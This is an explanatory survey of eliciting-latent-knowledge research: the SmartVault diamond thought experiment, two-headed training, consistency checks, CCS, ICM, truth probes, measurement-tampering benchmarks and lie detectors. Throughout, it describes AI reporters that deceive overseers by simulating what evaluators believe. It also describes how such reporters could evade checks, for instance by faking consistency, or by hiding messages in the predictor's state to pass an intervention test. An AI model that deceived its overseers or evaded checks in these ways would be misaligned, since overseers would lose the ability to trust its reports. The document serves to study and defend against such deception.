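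The assisted-evaluator simulator also has to predict what the assistants contribute. ARC said this simulator might be too slow or too complex for training to find, but thought showing this would require a new argument. The check-passing simulator must compute more as developers add checks, so penalties for inconsistent answers could make a speed penalty more effective.

Some of the penalties make a switching policy more likely. A reporter that translates except in the few cases where simulating the evaluator is faster has a lower penalty than one that always translates, even if translation is faster on average.

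An approval-seeking policy may do its own planning, and Christiano and colleagues expected that their methods would almost certainly break down in large models that do. *Musings on the Speed Prior* suggests one way this could happen. If a model searches for its own method of answering, the fastest search will tend to find methods that are easy to specify, whether or not they are fast to run. A penalty on computation time could therefore produce a model that searches for simple methods, and when the predictor is large, the simplest method may be to simulate the evaluator.

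## Making honest answers as easy to learn as predicted ones

A complexity penalty works badly when the system already contains a model of people, because simulating them then takes very few extra bits. In 2021, Christiano proposed a way to cancel the advantage this gives to simulation. A translator's rules for using language contain much of the same information as a model of how people talk, so a system that has the rules should need fewer bits to describe the people. If training counts that saving in the translator's favor, it can offset the added complexity of answering honestly.

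Hubinger (2021), in *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, finds it plausible that the translator could take its language from the model of people, but describes two cases in which this fails. In the first, the model describes people neuron by neuron and so contains no convenient dictionary. In the second, it describes how people reason in words, including their mistakes, and a translator that copied it would repeat them.

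### Two heads and two stages

Christiano's system has one world model and two heads, small components that turn the world model's contents into answers. The honest head translates between the words of the question and the contents of the world model. The predicting head passes the question to the modelled person as a string of characters and outputs the reply, so it works without encoding what "diamond" means.

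Suppose the world model takes N bits to describe, where N is about a trillion, the honest head takes 10,000, and the predicting head takes 1,000. An ordinary preference for simplicity then favors prediction, because the world model and predicting head together take N + 1,000 bits, while the world model and honest head take N + 10,000.

Christiano would instead have training favour systems that the following two-stage process is likely to produce:

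1. Specify both heads and half of the world model, leaving out everything about how people answer questions.
2. Fill in the rest at random, and keep trying until the two heads agree on a set of clean training questions.

The second stage makes some systems more likely than they would otherwise be. Let a be what the first stage specifies, b the rest, and G the condition that the heads agree. *Understanding the two head strategy for teaching ML* (2022) gives the new probability of a pair that satisfies the condition as

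p(a, b) / p(G | a)

If only 1 in 1,024 ways of filling in the rest makes the heads agree, each of those ways becomes 1,024 times as likely, which saves 10 bits. A comment on the post compares this to a lock. Almost anything can push open an unlocked door, but a locked one needs a particular key, so the lock's design reveals a lot about the key.

Here the honest head is the lock and the model of people is the key. Most randomly chosen people would not use "diamond" or "thief" as the honest head does. If they are as unlikely to use language correctly as a randomly chosen head, only about one in 2^10,000 will agree with it, and agreement saves 10,000 bits. The total is then

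(N/2 + 11,000) + (N/2 − 10,000) = N + 1,000

This equals the cost of prediction alone.

The saving depends on a varied set of questions. If randomly chosen people answered yes-or-no questions by guessing, each question would halve the share who agreed with the honest head, so saving 10,000 bits would take about 10,000 questions. The saving also shrinks if random worlds tend to produce competent speakers. Christiano's extreme example is a world model that simulates physics from the Big Bang until language evolves. He thought iterated amplification could handle such cases, but did not go into the details.

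Requiring the two heads to agree can't save many more bits than it takes to specify the honest head. The second stage could always produce agreement by building a copy of the honest head into the world model for the predicting head to consult. That takes about 10,000 bits, so at least about one in 2^10,000 ways of filling in the rest of the model must make the heads agree. Christiano therefore believed that the method could make honest answers as easy to learn as predicted ones, but not easier.

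This analysis models gradient descent as filling in networks at random until one works, which real training doesn't do. A practical version would alternate between steps that fit the labels and steps that account for agreement. Christiano was fairly optimistic about finding an efficient algorithm, but neither he nor Hubinger reported an experiment.

### Why the two heads need not be identical

A commenter on Hubinger's post objected that if the heads must always agree, the process might as well generate one head and copy it. Hubinger replied that the two heads are different functions that agree only when the world model contains the right people. Stating this condition adds to the complexity counted in the first stage, but less complexity is then counted in the second stage because the condition is met.

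Two copies of the predicting head agree whatever people the world model contains, so they get no reduction in bits. But the second copy adds almost no bits, so the pair still totals about N + 1,000 bits. This pair therefore ties with the pair that has an honest head.

*Understanding the two head strategy for teaching ML* describes the method more generally as a search for the two simplest solutions that differ in a meaningful way. The post suggests trying it on image recognition, to find the second-simplest way to recognise a dog. A developer who used the search to find an honest head and a predicting head would still need a way to tell which was which.

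### Using mistakes to break the tie

Christiano next uses two labelling processes. In the simple process, a person in the situation answers the question. In the reliable process, people consult recordings, other witnesses and AI assistants, as in amplification. A small dataset contains only questions that the simple process gets right. A larger one adds questions that the simple process gets wrong and the reliable process corrects, perhaps a tenth as many as in the small dataset.

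The two heads have to agree only on the small dataset, but the first head must also fit the large one. This rules out a first head that predicts the simple process, but not one that predicts the reliable process, which Christiano supposes takes 2,000 bits to specify.

| First head | Second head | Cost of heads | Saved by agreement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | Predicts simple process | 11,000 | 10,000 | N + 1,000 |
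| Honest | Predicts reliable process | 12,000 | 10,000 | N + 2,000 |
| Honest | Honest | 10,000 | 0 | N + 10,000 |
| Predicts reliable process | Predicts reliable process | 2,000 | 0 | N + 2,000 |
| Predicts reliable process | Honest | 12,000 | 10,000 | N + 2,000 |
| Predicts reliable process | Predicts simple process | At least 2,000 | Assumed below 1,000 | More than N + 1,000 |

The top pair wins by up to 1,000 bits, and its first head is honest. But this lead is small compared with the quantities it depends on. If agreement saved 8,900 bits instead of 10,000, the top pair would need N + 2,100 bits, and two heads that predict the reliable process would win. They would also win if predicting that process took only 900 bits.

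Christiano expected the reliable process to be harder to predict because it uses AI assistants. A model can't easily simulate other systems as large as itself, so it might have to work out indirectly what a group of them would conclude. But he worried that predicting the simple process efficiently might require similar indirect methods, which would remove the difference in difficulty.

The bottom row also assumes that the two predicting heads agree without much help from the second stage, because the reliable process usually accepts the simple answer. If their agreement were surprising enough to save 1,500 bits, this pair might need only N + 500 bits and have the lowest total. Christiano called his assumptions as a whole somewhat heroic.

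The labels must also be clean, and the questions must have definite answers. Another commenter pointed out that an open question such as "How should we protect the diamond?" has many honest answers. A head that had to match a particular person's answer might need to predict that person. Christiano suggested a weaker condition, that the honest answer only has to look plausible to that person. Hubinger was more willing to train on narrow questions and hope that the honest head would also answer open ones.

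### How a simulator can get the same discount

Hubinger's analysis replaces the second head with a check that the first stage can write. The check might test whether honest and predicted answers agree, but it could impose any other condition. A simulator also becomes easier to learn if it can specify a short condition that few world models meet.

For example, the simulator could require the world model to be logically consistent. The translator can impose this condition too, but its savings from consistency and agreement may overlap. Suppose consistency saves 3,000 bits after subtracting the bits needed to describe it, and agreement saves 10,000, but together they save only 11,000 because consistency already settles some facts about language. The simulator then needs N − 2,000 bits in total, and the translator needs N. Hubinger suggests adding further rounds, so that the system meets the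 consistency condition before it specifies the honest head. The honest head could then get the same saving, though he had not worked this out fully.

A more damaging check requires the system to predict one half of each training input from the other half. Passing it may take an almost complete model of the world, including how people talk, so requiring the heads to agree would save little. Hubinger considered this probably fatal to the original proposal. He suggests instead testing agreement on every possible input, so that the check contains no information about the training data. In practice, a second AI would act as an adversary and search for inputs on which the heads disagree.

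People would give wrong answers on many of those inputs, so the check has to skip questions they can't be expected to understand. It can't skip every question the heads disagree on, because then every system would pass. Hubinger had no short definition of what people should understand, though he expected one existed.

The repair also creates a problem that Hubinger calls "humans with rocks for brains". If the modelled people understand nothing, the check skips every question and the system passes. Such people couldn't produce the training answers, so they wouldn't appear in the final system, but they still count towards the share of world models that pass. If one in 16 world models contains them, passing the check can save at most 4 bits. Hubinger thought this was basically fatal to the repaired version unless someone could define a set of basic factual questions without referring to the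 model of people.

The second stage can also choose people whose behavior makes the world simpler to specify. For example, if they never choose to live for a million years, the system doesn't need to specify what they would say if they did. To remove this incentive, Christiano had suggested holding the honest head fixed while training improves agreement. Hubinger's version gives a factor-of-two advantage against choosing people this way, which might not be enough in severe cases.

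Dividing the system between the stages is also difficult. If the penalty is the sum of squared changes to the parameters, changing a parameter by 2 in one stage adds 4 to the penalty, while changing it by 1 in each stage adds a total of 2. This favours spreading every part of the system over both stages instead of leaving the model of people to the second. Hubinger suggests using a network that can grow as needed, with a penalty proportional to its size.

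### When the translator costs more than the model of people

The proposal was designed for a simulator that uses the world model's knowledge of people. Later in 2021, Christiano and colleagues focused on reporters that contain their own model of people. Suppose, as in the earlier illustration, that a large predictor needs 10 million bits of translation rules, while a complete model of people takes 1 million. If agreement saves bits only on the model of people, it can save at most 1 million, and the honest head would still be 9 million bits behind.

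They therefore proposed using the same idea to shorten the translator. If the predictor describes the world in terms of quarks, the developer doesn't need to specify which arrangements of quarks are diamonds. The reporter could start with a few facts, such as that diamonds are rare, hard, sparkly and found in the Earth's mantle, and training would search for a rule that fits them. Everything else people know about diamonds would follow from the rule, so the translator might be shorter than a model of people.

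The search could also return the human simulator, whose answers fit the same facts. To prevent this, the developer would need a short description of a family of rules that includes the translator and excludes the simulator. Training could look for such a description, but Christiano and colleagues didn't know whether one exists.

### Learning to translate in small steps

The sequence of reporters from the 2022 contest spreads the difficulty of learning the translator over many small updates. According to the Alignment Research Center, Derek Shiller, Beth Barnes and Nate Thomas, and Oam Patel won prizes for versions of this idea. The idea resembles a common hope among machine learning researchers that a system trained to be honest early on will stay honest, because each update needed to preserve honesty is smaller than a switch to dishonesty.

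The hope fails in ARC's counterexample, in which a predictor acquires a second way of modelling the world. If translating the new model takes 3 million bits of rules and simulating people takes 1 million, adding a simulator is a smaller update than adding the translation rules, even while the new model has only 1% of the weight in the predictions.

The predictor might have its own way of converting between the two models, which the reporter could reuse. In the Game of Life, for example, the predictor could track moving objects in most places and, where it needs more detail, convert them into cells. ARC replied that a predictor may improve more by using the same bits for the new model, until that model replaces the old one.

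Testing different topics wouldn't necessarily reveal where the resulting switching policy stops translating. The reporter might answer the same question about the diamond honestly in one situation and simulate the evaluator in another, depending on which model the predictor used.

### Which simulators remain

If Christiano's assumptions hold, the two-headed method removes the plain simulator's advantage, and labels from the reliable process then rule that simulator out. The best-inference simulator may fit those labels, so the method excludes it only if specifying it takes more bits than specifying the plain simulator. This seems likely because the best-inference simulator has to correct the plain simulator's mistakes, but nobody has estimated the difference.

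The assisted-evaluator simulator is the head that takes 2,000 bits to specify in the table. It fits every label, so its only disadvantage is its extra 1,000 bits. A check-passing simulator might need even more bits if it also has to predict the agreement test, but it could instead exploit one of the loopholes Hubinger found. The calculation leaves out the approval-seeking policy, which might also take few bits to specify if it can use the world model's knowledge of people to pursue approval.

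## Checking answers for consistency

The two-headed method compares two answers to the same question. A developer can also compare one reporter's answers across different situations. People may not be able to tell whether a single answer is true, but they can often see that two answers are inconsistent.

An evaluator simulator is likely to give inconsistent answers because it treats each situation separately. Suppose the thief's screen covers the empty pedestal completely on one night but leaves a strip of it showing on an otherwise identical night. The translator would report both thefts, but the simulator would report only the visible one. Christiano and colleagues propose penalising reporters for such inconsistencies.

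### Correlations that expose a simulator

Some inconsistencies appear only across many situations. In an example from Christiano and colleagues, a thief will take the diamond unless the SmartVault intervenes. The SmartVault's actions normally have a 1% chance of stopping the thief and a 1% chance of tampering with the camera so that the diamond appears safe. But some actions involve repeated memory accesses that help disable the camera, which raises the chance of tampering to 49%. The predictor accounts for this increase. People can see the memory accesses but think they are harmless, so they still put the chance at 1%.

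When the memory accesses occur, the predicted video shows a safe diamond about half the time. The simulator has to interpret these videos using the human picture of the world, in which a successful defence and tampering are equally likely explanations. Its answers across all cases with memory accesses therefore imply the following probabilities.

| Reporter | Tampering | Diamond safe | Both | Both, if the two were independent |
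|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator | 25% | 25% | Under 1% | About 6% |
| Translator | 49% | 1% | About 0.5% | About 0.5% |

The simulator's answers almost never report both tampering and a safe diamond, although neither prevents the other. To penalise this, the developer could estimate how often each combination of four facts appears in the reporter's answers: the memory accesses, the tampering, the diamond's safety and its safe appearance. A person would then rate how plausible the pattern is. They wouldn't need to know how the accesses affect the camera, because the pattern looks wrong without that knowledge.

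### Whether a reporter can fake consistency

Once training includes these checks, a reporter can learn to pass them. Whether this defeats the defence depends on whether a consistent false story exists and whether the reporter can find one with less computation than translation takes.

Christiano and colleagues suspect that some set of false answers can always pass a consistency check. Otherwise, consistency alone would be enough to establish the truth, whereas people usually need other standards to choose between consistent theories, such as a preference for simple ones that have worked before. They sketch how a reporter could cheat the correlation test. It would start with the simulator's answers, look for pairs of facts that are suspiciously correlated in them, and adjust the answers to weaken the correlation while still accounting for the video. In the example, it would claim somewhat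 more often that the camera was compromised and the diamond was safe.

A reporter that predicts its overseer could need a lot of computation to keep its answers consistent. If the developer chooses comparisons at random, the reporter can't determine in advance which other situations its answers will be checked against, and forty yes-or-no details are enough to describe about a trillion variants of one night. Honest answers are consistent without this extra computation, so a penalty on computation might favour the translator.

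But most of the computation needed to fake consistency depends on the human model of the world, which doesn't grow with the predictor. The main exception is that the reporter needs information about which way people are wrong about the memory accesses. The obvious way to get it is to run the full predictor several times, but a rougher model might be enough. Suppose the compute needed to run a model is proportional to its size, and the human model has size N, the rougher model 2N and the predictor 10¹² × N. A million runs of the rougher model would then take 500,000 times less compute than one run of the predictor. Christiano and colleagues still thought that some other check might give translation a large computational advantage.

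The researchers were probably most excited about examining why a reporter's answers are consistent. Suppose one part of the predictor's network represents whether the diamond is present after ten minutes, another represents whether it is present after eleven, and a strong connection links them. A translator's answers about the two moments agree because they reveal this connection, while a simulator's agree because it searches for a story that people would accept. Training could favour reporters whose consistency has a simpler explanation, but the researchers couldn't yet define what counts as an explanation.

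### Continuity, interventions and agreement

Sam Marks won a prize in the 2022 contest for proposing that a reporter's answers should change only slightly when the world changes only slightly. In the Alignment Research Center's example, a thief takes one second to raise a screen in front of the camera, then half a second, halving the time at each attempt. If the camera takes 300 frames a second, frames are 3.3 milliseconds apart. The ninth attempt takes 3.9 milliseconds and must appear in at least one frame, but the tenth takes about 2 milliseconds and can fall between frames. If it does, the simulator reports nine thefts and then a safe diamond, while the translator reports ten thefts.

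To penalise the simulator's sudden change, a developer has to measure how much the world has changed. The most direct measure is the distance between the predictor's activations in two situations. However, the predictor might store its knowledge as sentences, where adding "not" completely changes the facts with only a slight change in the activations. The translator's answers should then change suddenly, so it would be penalised. Training the predictor to use a smoother representation doesn't clearly help, because a small change in a ball's momentum can greatly change where it ends up. ARC had not found a definition of continuity that reliably favoured the translator.

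Abram Demski proposed testing whether a reporter's answers respond sensibly to changes in the predictor:

1. The developer takes a situation in which the reporter says the diamond is safe, and asks what would follow if it had been stolen.
2. A search finds the smallest change to the predictor's state that makes the reporter say the diamond is gone.
3. The predictor recomputes everything that depends on the changed variables.
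4. The reporter answers other questions about the new state, and a person judges whether the answers are plausible.

The translator reads the variables that represent the diamond, so changing its answer also changes the theft's later effects. The simulator instead reads the video. Because the predictor computes the video last, changing only the video might flip the simulator's answer without producing any of the events that should follow a theft.

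This works best if each answer depends on a small, fixed part of the predictor. If the predictor stores sentences in no fixed order, it may be hard to change one fact without disturbing others. A reporter can also pass the check by using one part of the predictor's state for messages. If that part looks normal, the reporter simulates a person watching the video. If it has changed, the reporter treats the change as an instruction, such as "pretend the diamond is gone", and simulates a person who believes the diamond is gone. Writing the message requires a smaller change than constructing a realistic theft, so the search selects it, and the later answers are all consistent. Random noise might erase a short message, but the reporter could use one that is repeated in many places.

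Other entrants suggested training many reporters from different data or random starting points and keeping those that agree with the rest. If 19 of 20 reporters simulate the same evaluator and the other is a translator, this procedure keeps the 19 and rejects the translator. ARC replied that agreement can help only if the group already contains translators, and that producing even one would solve most of the problem. An earlier proposal to heed any single reporter's alarm avoids the majority vote but still requires at least one honest reporter.

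### Contrast-Consistent Search

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) used consistency to look for knowledge inside real language models. Its method, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), doesn't need to be given the correct answers. It writes each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and records the model's activations for both versions. It then subtracts the average activations for each ending from the activations of the versions with that ending, so that a probe can't succeed by recognising the last word.

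A linear probe then turns the activations into a probability that the statement is true. Let p⁺ be the probability for the "Yes" version and p⁻ the probability for the "No" version. Training minimises the average of

[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term penalises probabilities that don't add up to 1. A probe could satisfy it by outputting 0.5 every time, so the second term penalises probabilities near 0.5.

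Suppose the question is whether the diamond is on its pedestal. A thief has taken it, but a guard who watched the video believes it is still there.

| Probe | p⁺ | p⁻ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the truth | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.0001 |
| Reads the guard's opinion | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Undecided | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Accepts both answers | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.9405 |

For the probe that reads the guard's opinion, the first term is (0.99 − 0.99)² = 0 and the second is 0.01² = 0.0001. The truth-reading probe gives the same two probabilities in the opposite order, so its loss is also 0.0001. CCS therefore penalises indecision and contradiction, but its loss is the same for the truth and the guard's mistake. It also doesn't determine which of a probe's two outputs means "true". Burns and colleagues used whichever labelling gave the higher accuracy, though they also described a possible way to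 choose the labelling without correct answers.

They tested six models on ten sets of questions, and left one model out of the averages because it had already trained on most of the questions. CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after correcting for their tendency to favour one option. A probe trained on correct labels reached 83.7%.

They also put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt to mislead the models. This had little effect on most models, but it lowered the accuracy of one model's answers from 80.4% to 70.9%. CCS accuracy on the same model rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%. The result suggests that activations can contain correct information that is missing from a model's answers. However, correctly answered questions had a similar effect, so the unfamiliar format may have caused the drop.

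### What CCS finds besides truth

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proves that the problem with the guard arises for any rule h that assigns 0 or 1 to each question, such as whether it contains an even number of letters. If p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h, the two probabilities always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, so the loss is 0. The paper also proves that, for a symmetrical version of the loss, any probe can be transformed to give any desired set of yes-or-no answers without changing its loss.

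These theorems don't show that training will find such a probe, or that a weighted sum of activations can express it. To see what CCS finds in practice, Farquhar and colleagues added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to prompts that contained film reviews. With Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, the probes' accuracy at telling positive reviews from negative ones fell to 50%, the same as guessing. In many training runs, the probes identified the added word perfectly.

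In another test, the prompt said that a character named Alice thought a review was positive or negative, again at random. The probes mostly learned Alice's stated opinion instead of whether the review was positive. A third test only implied her opinion. Alice answered example questions correctly except those about companies, which she got wrong because she disliked capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting values, then gave Alice's wrong answers about companies but remained accurate on other topics.

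The experiments with Alice are close to the simulator problem, but they don't prove that the probes read a representation of her beliefs. When the prompt stated her opinion, a probe could have checked whether the word in the opinion matched the word in the answer. Two other unsupervised methods also remained mostly accurate about companies. The evidence better supports the more general claim that the consistency loss doesn't single out truth.

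The loss may not have contributed much to the original results either. Burns and colleagues had also tried a simpler method that ignored consistency and took the direction in which the differences between paired activations varied most. It averaged 70.1% accuracy, 1.1 percentage points below CCS. Farquhar and colleagues found that the two methods agreed more often than their accuracy alone would explain, which suggests that both find whatever is most prominent in the activations. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) notes that CCS removes the most prominent difference, between the "Yes" and "No" endings, but that the next most prominent difference needn't reflect knowledge.

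Adding more rules of logic to the check might exclude random words, but Farquhar and colleagues expect the beliefs of simulated people to still pass. Representing what political groups, cultures and famous people believe can help a model predict internet text, and those beliefs can also obey the rules. Stricter rules could exclude a simulator of someone who contradicts himself, but they would not exclude a simulator of a more careful person with the same mistaken picture of the world.

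### Training against irrelevant cues

A developer can also check a model's ordinary answers for consistency. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, looked for violations of simple rules in tasks where people can't easily judge correctness. They found a chess engine that gave opposing evaluations to equivalent positions, and GPT-4 forecasts in which sports records got worse over time. An AI judge granted a defendant bail only after the researchers had added a crime to the defendant's record. In each case, at least one answer must be wrong, even if nobody knows the right one. Passing the checks is weaker evidence that the answers are right, since a chess engine that called every position equal would also pass.

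Bias-augmented consistency training applies the idea during training. The developer asks the model a question without a misleading cue and saves its answer. The developer then adds a cue, such as a user's preference for a wrong option, and trains the model to give the saved answer anyway. *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (2024) tested nine kinds of bias and found that training against one reduced the other eight. The method doesn't need correct answers, but it needs a version of the prompt without the bias. This is a problem for biases such as a preference for the first option, because a list of options always has some order.

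In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) compared this method with one that makes the model's activations consistent. Their activation loss is the average squared difference between the model's activations with the cue and the original model's activations without it, measured over the ending that both prompts share. In a preliminary test, they copied activations from the clean prompt into a small model while it processed the prompt with the cue. The model avoided the user's wrong suggestion 86% of the time, up from 49%. Copying activations at only one layer gave 65%, so the cue's influence must have passed through several layers.

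Both kinds of training reduced sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users' mistaken views, by similar amounts. The tests covered Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and several smaller models. Training on answers did not reduce accuracy on the same exam questions when they included no suggestion. It was also better than training on activations at preventing jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into fulfilling harmful requests.

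The saved answer may still be false. Irpan and colleagues note that consistency training makes existing good behaviour more robust but doesn't teach new good behaviour. In the earlier example of the engineer and the jewellers, the simulator that predicts whoever is asking changes its answer when a jeweller mentions a suspicion, so consistency training penalises it. The simulator that always predicts the engineer gives the same answer with or without the comment, so training doesn't penalise it, even if the engineer is wrong.

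### Internal coherence maximisation

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, used consistency to produce the labels themselves. Their method, internal coherence maximisation (ICM), searches for a set of labels that a pretrained model finds mutually predictable and that contains few contradictions. For examples xᵢ with labels yᵢ, the score is

α × Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled examples) − number of contradictions

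where α sets the balance between the two parts. Suppose the task is to judge answers to sums. If the model can recognise from the other labels that "true" means mathematically correct, it can predict each remaining label with confidence. Labelling every answer "true" would also be predictable, so the second part penalises cases such as two different answers to the same sum that both have the label "true".

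The search usually starts with about eight random labels, then adds or revises one at a time and resolves any contradictions. It keeps every change that raises the score and occasionally one that lowers it, which helps it escape poor early choices. The developer then trains the model on the resulting labels.

With Llama 3 models, ICM matched training on correct labels for mathematics and for questions about common misconceptions. On comparisons of chatbot replies, it did better than training on crowdworkers' labels. Wen and colleagues also tested whether it could tell which of two blog posts was written by a man. ICM and training on correct labels were both right 80% of the time, while five human annotators averaged about 60%. A simulator of those annotators would have scored about 60%, so the result is good evidence that ICM can bring out abilities that ordinary evaluators lack. But a writer's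 gender is a familiar human concept, unlike the undiscovered transistor effect.

The researchers also trained an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet, using a reward model trained on labels from ICM. On average, it scored about as well as an assistant trained with human labels, doing better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code. These scores are another reward model's ratings, so they don't establish that the assistant reports everything it knows.

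ICM failed when the intended concept wasn't prominent in the model. Wen and colleagues invented a preference for poems that mention the sun and asked only which of two poems was better. ICM did no better than guessing, because nothing in the task pointed to that preference.

ICM can score a mistaken picture of the world higher than the truth. Suppose it has to label 100 statements about the SmartVault. If the model assigns each true label a probability of 0.9 given the others, the log probabilities sum to about −15 bits. If it assigns a probability of 0.95 to each label that matches what a guard would believe, they sum to about −7 bits. Both sets of labels may be free of contradictions, but ICM would choose the guard's beliefs because their total is higher.

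*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a theoretical account of this dependence. It defines coherence as the joint probability that a pretrained model assigns to its behaviours, and shows that maximising it amounts to preferring the shortest description under that model. Debate and ICM both fit this framework. The paper also proves that self-improvement succeeds when the pretrained model closely approximates the process that generated the data. For the SmartVault, this theorem doesn't settle whether a model trained on human writing would assign a higher probability to the facts of an undetectable theft than to the account people would give of it.

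### Changing users and a stable evaluator

Each method penalises a different kind of inconsistency and therefore lets different simulators pass.

| Method | Inconsistency it penalises | Simulator that can pass |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing nearly identical situations | Reporting the same tampering only where people can see it | One that predicts the comparison |
| CCS | Giving a statement and its negation probabilities that don't add up to 1 | One that reads a character's definite opinions |
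| Training answers against cues | Changing an answer to suit the user | One that always predicts the same evaluator |
| Training activations against cues | Processing the same words differently after a cue | One whose model of the evaluator ignores the cue |
| ICM | Labels that contradict or fail to predict one another | One that follows a coherent set of mistaken beliefs |

The plain simulator therefore fails the consistency check if it adapts to each user, but can pass if it always predicts one evaluator with settled views. Comparing situations can still expose it if people recognise the tampering in at least one of them. If no evaluator would notice the transistor theft in any version, the simulator always says the diamond is safe, so the comparison finds no inconsistency. The correlation test might expose the best-inference and assisted-evaluator simulators even in that case, because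 their explanations can leave strange patterns across many cases.

A check-passing simulator adjusts its answers to remove those patterns if doing so takes little enough computation. A switching policy risks detection when a comparison includes both a case it translates and a case where it simulates the evaluator. An approval-seeking policy that also plans the SmartVault's actions can avoid plans for which people have a revealing comparison.

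## Probing for what the model believes

A model's answers can be false but perfectly consistent with one another. In that case, a developer can examine the network's activations, which may still record that the diamond is gone. The developer trains a probe to read this record and compares its output with the model's answer. If the model answers that the diamond is safe but the probe gives that statement a probability of 3%, the developer has a reason to reject the plan, even if nobody has noticed the screen in front of the camera.

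Contrast-Consistent Search looks for such a record without labels. Most other probes learn from statements that people have marked as true or false.

### How a linear probe works

The developer runs the model on many labelled statements and stores its activations at one layer, usually near the end of each statement. For each statement this gives a list of numbers, h, which may be thousands of entries long. A linear probe turns the list into a probability that the statement is true:

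p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h + b))

Here w · h is the weighted sum of the activations. Training the probe leaves the model unchanged and adjusts only the weights w and the constant b, until p is close to 1 for true statements and close to 0 for false ones.

Suppose there are only two activations, the weights are 1.5 and 0.5, and b is −1. A statement with activations 2 and −1 gets a sum of 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, so p is about 82%. One with activations −1 and 1 gets a sum of −2, so p is about 12%.

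The probe's only input is the model's activations. It is too simple to analyze a video as a person would, so it can't simulate an evaluator by itself. But if the model has already predicted what the evaluator will think, the probe can extract that prediction as easily as anything else in the activations.

Researchers often evaluate probes by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1.

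### Models that make mistakes for Bob

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (Mallen et al., 2023) introduces 12 datasets for training models to make mistakes when the prompt contains "Bob". The models answered correctly when the prompt contained "Alice", and the probes learned from the "Alice" prompts.

On Bob's prompts, the best probe recovered 89% of the gap in AUROC between truthful and untruthful contexts. When the test questions were harder than the training questions, it still recovered about 75% of the gap. Its AUROC was 0.79, compared with a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87. Probes on the middle layers were especially good at identifying the right answer regardless of what the model said.

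In Alice's prompts, the right answer is also the model's next answer, so a probe trained there might learn to read either. Mallen and colleagues therefore tested the probes on questions where Alice and Bob disagree. The results are good evidence that the probes weren't just reading the model's next answer. However, the right answer in Bob's prompts is also the one Alice would give. A model that has learned both characters might represent Alice's answer even when she isn't mentioned, and a probe that read it would score just as well.

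### Detecting measurement tampering

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) introduced four tasks that are closer to the SmartVault. Each example has several measurements meant to show whether something happened. The measurements are always right in a trusted set of examples, but in an untrusted set they can all look good when the desired outcome didn't happen, which the researchers call a fake positive.

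| Task | Measurements | How every measurement can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Is a diamond still in a vault simulated by a short program? | The vault's greatest shine, its greatest hardness and its printed contents | The program removes the diamond, leaves a hard rock and rewrites the other two readings |
| Will an AI in a story reach its profit target? | Three checks by an auditor, with results predicted by GPT-4 | The AI forges the bank's website and records |
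| Does a text meet a certain condition? | Three features that the condition would add to a rewritten text | Other conditions add similar features |
| Is a function correct? | Test results | A faulty function passes every test |

A model first learns to predict the measurements. Its activations must then contain a direction for "they all look good", which is what an evaluator who trusted the measurements would conclude. The aim is to find a different direction that separates real positives from fake ones, without true labels for the untrusted set.

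The simplest method is to train a new probe on the trusted set, in the hope that it tracks the outcome instead of the measurements. Another method first removes an unwanted direction from every activation vector, then trains the probe on the trusted set. This direction is the difference between the average activations of untrusted examples whose measurements all look good and those of the other untrusted examples.

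A third method trains a probe on failed tampering. If the vault prints "Diamond" but the hardness reading is wrong, something has probably interfered with the vault. The probe learns to tell such examples from trusted ones, in the hope that successful tampering looks similar. A fourth method looks for untrusted examples that seem unlike the trusted ones, and a fifth changes how the model learns to predict the measurements.

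Roger and colleagues compared these methods with probes trained on the true labels. For the diamond task, they report in their summary that four methods came close to the probe with true labels, but in their detailed results they report that none did, though four beat the simple baselines. On the stories, learning from failed tampering worked best but was far from perfect. It also helped with the text conditions. On the functions, no method beat the simplest baselines.

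The probes trained only on trusted stories, which had clean, easy labels, did worse than guessing because they tended to score fake positives above real ones on harder cases. The two tasks with the weakest results contained no failed attempts that left strong evidence of tampering, so it is unclear how much of the weakness was due to the methods. None of the examples came from a system trained to evade detection.

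### Detecting lies

Later experiments replaced fixed datasets with models instructed or trained to be dishonest. In *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025), researchers prompted models to give fake answers to harmful requests. Linear probes flagged over 99% of the fake answers and under 5% of the control answers. On maths problems, where the researchers could check the answers, probes worked fairly well for the larger models but failed for the smaller ones.

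Such figures can depend on small details. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that a probe caught at least 96% of lies while wrongly flagging 1% of honest answers. Cooney, Africa and Irving (*Did you lie?*, 2026) replicated this work at the UK's AI Security Institute and found a discrepancy in the code that set the probe's threshold. After they corrected it, the probe caught 73.2% of lies.

Cooney and colleagues questioned whether the models in earlier tests were lying. They define a lie as a false statement that the model believes to be false. A model trained to claim that the sky is green might have come to believe it, or might say it by reflex, without believing anything about the sky. They surveyed seven families of models trained to hide something and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding.

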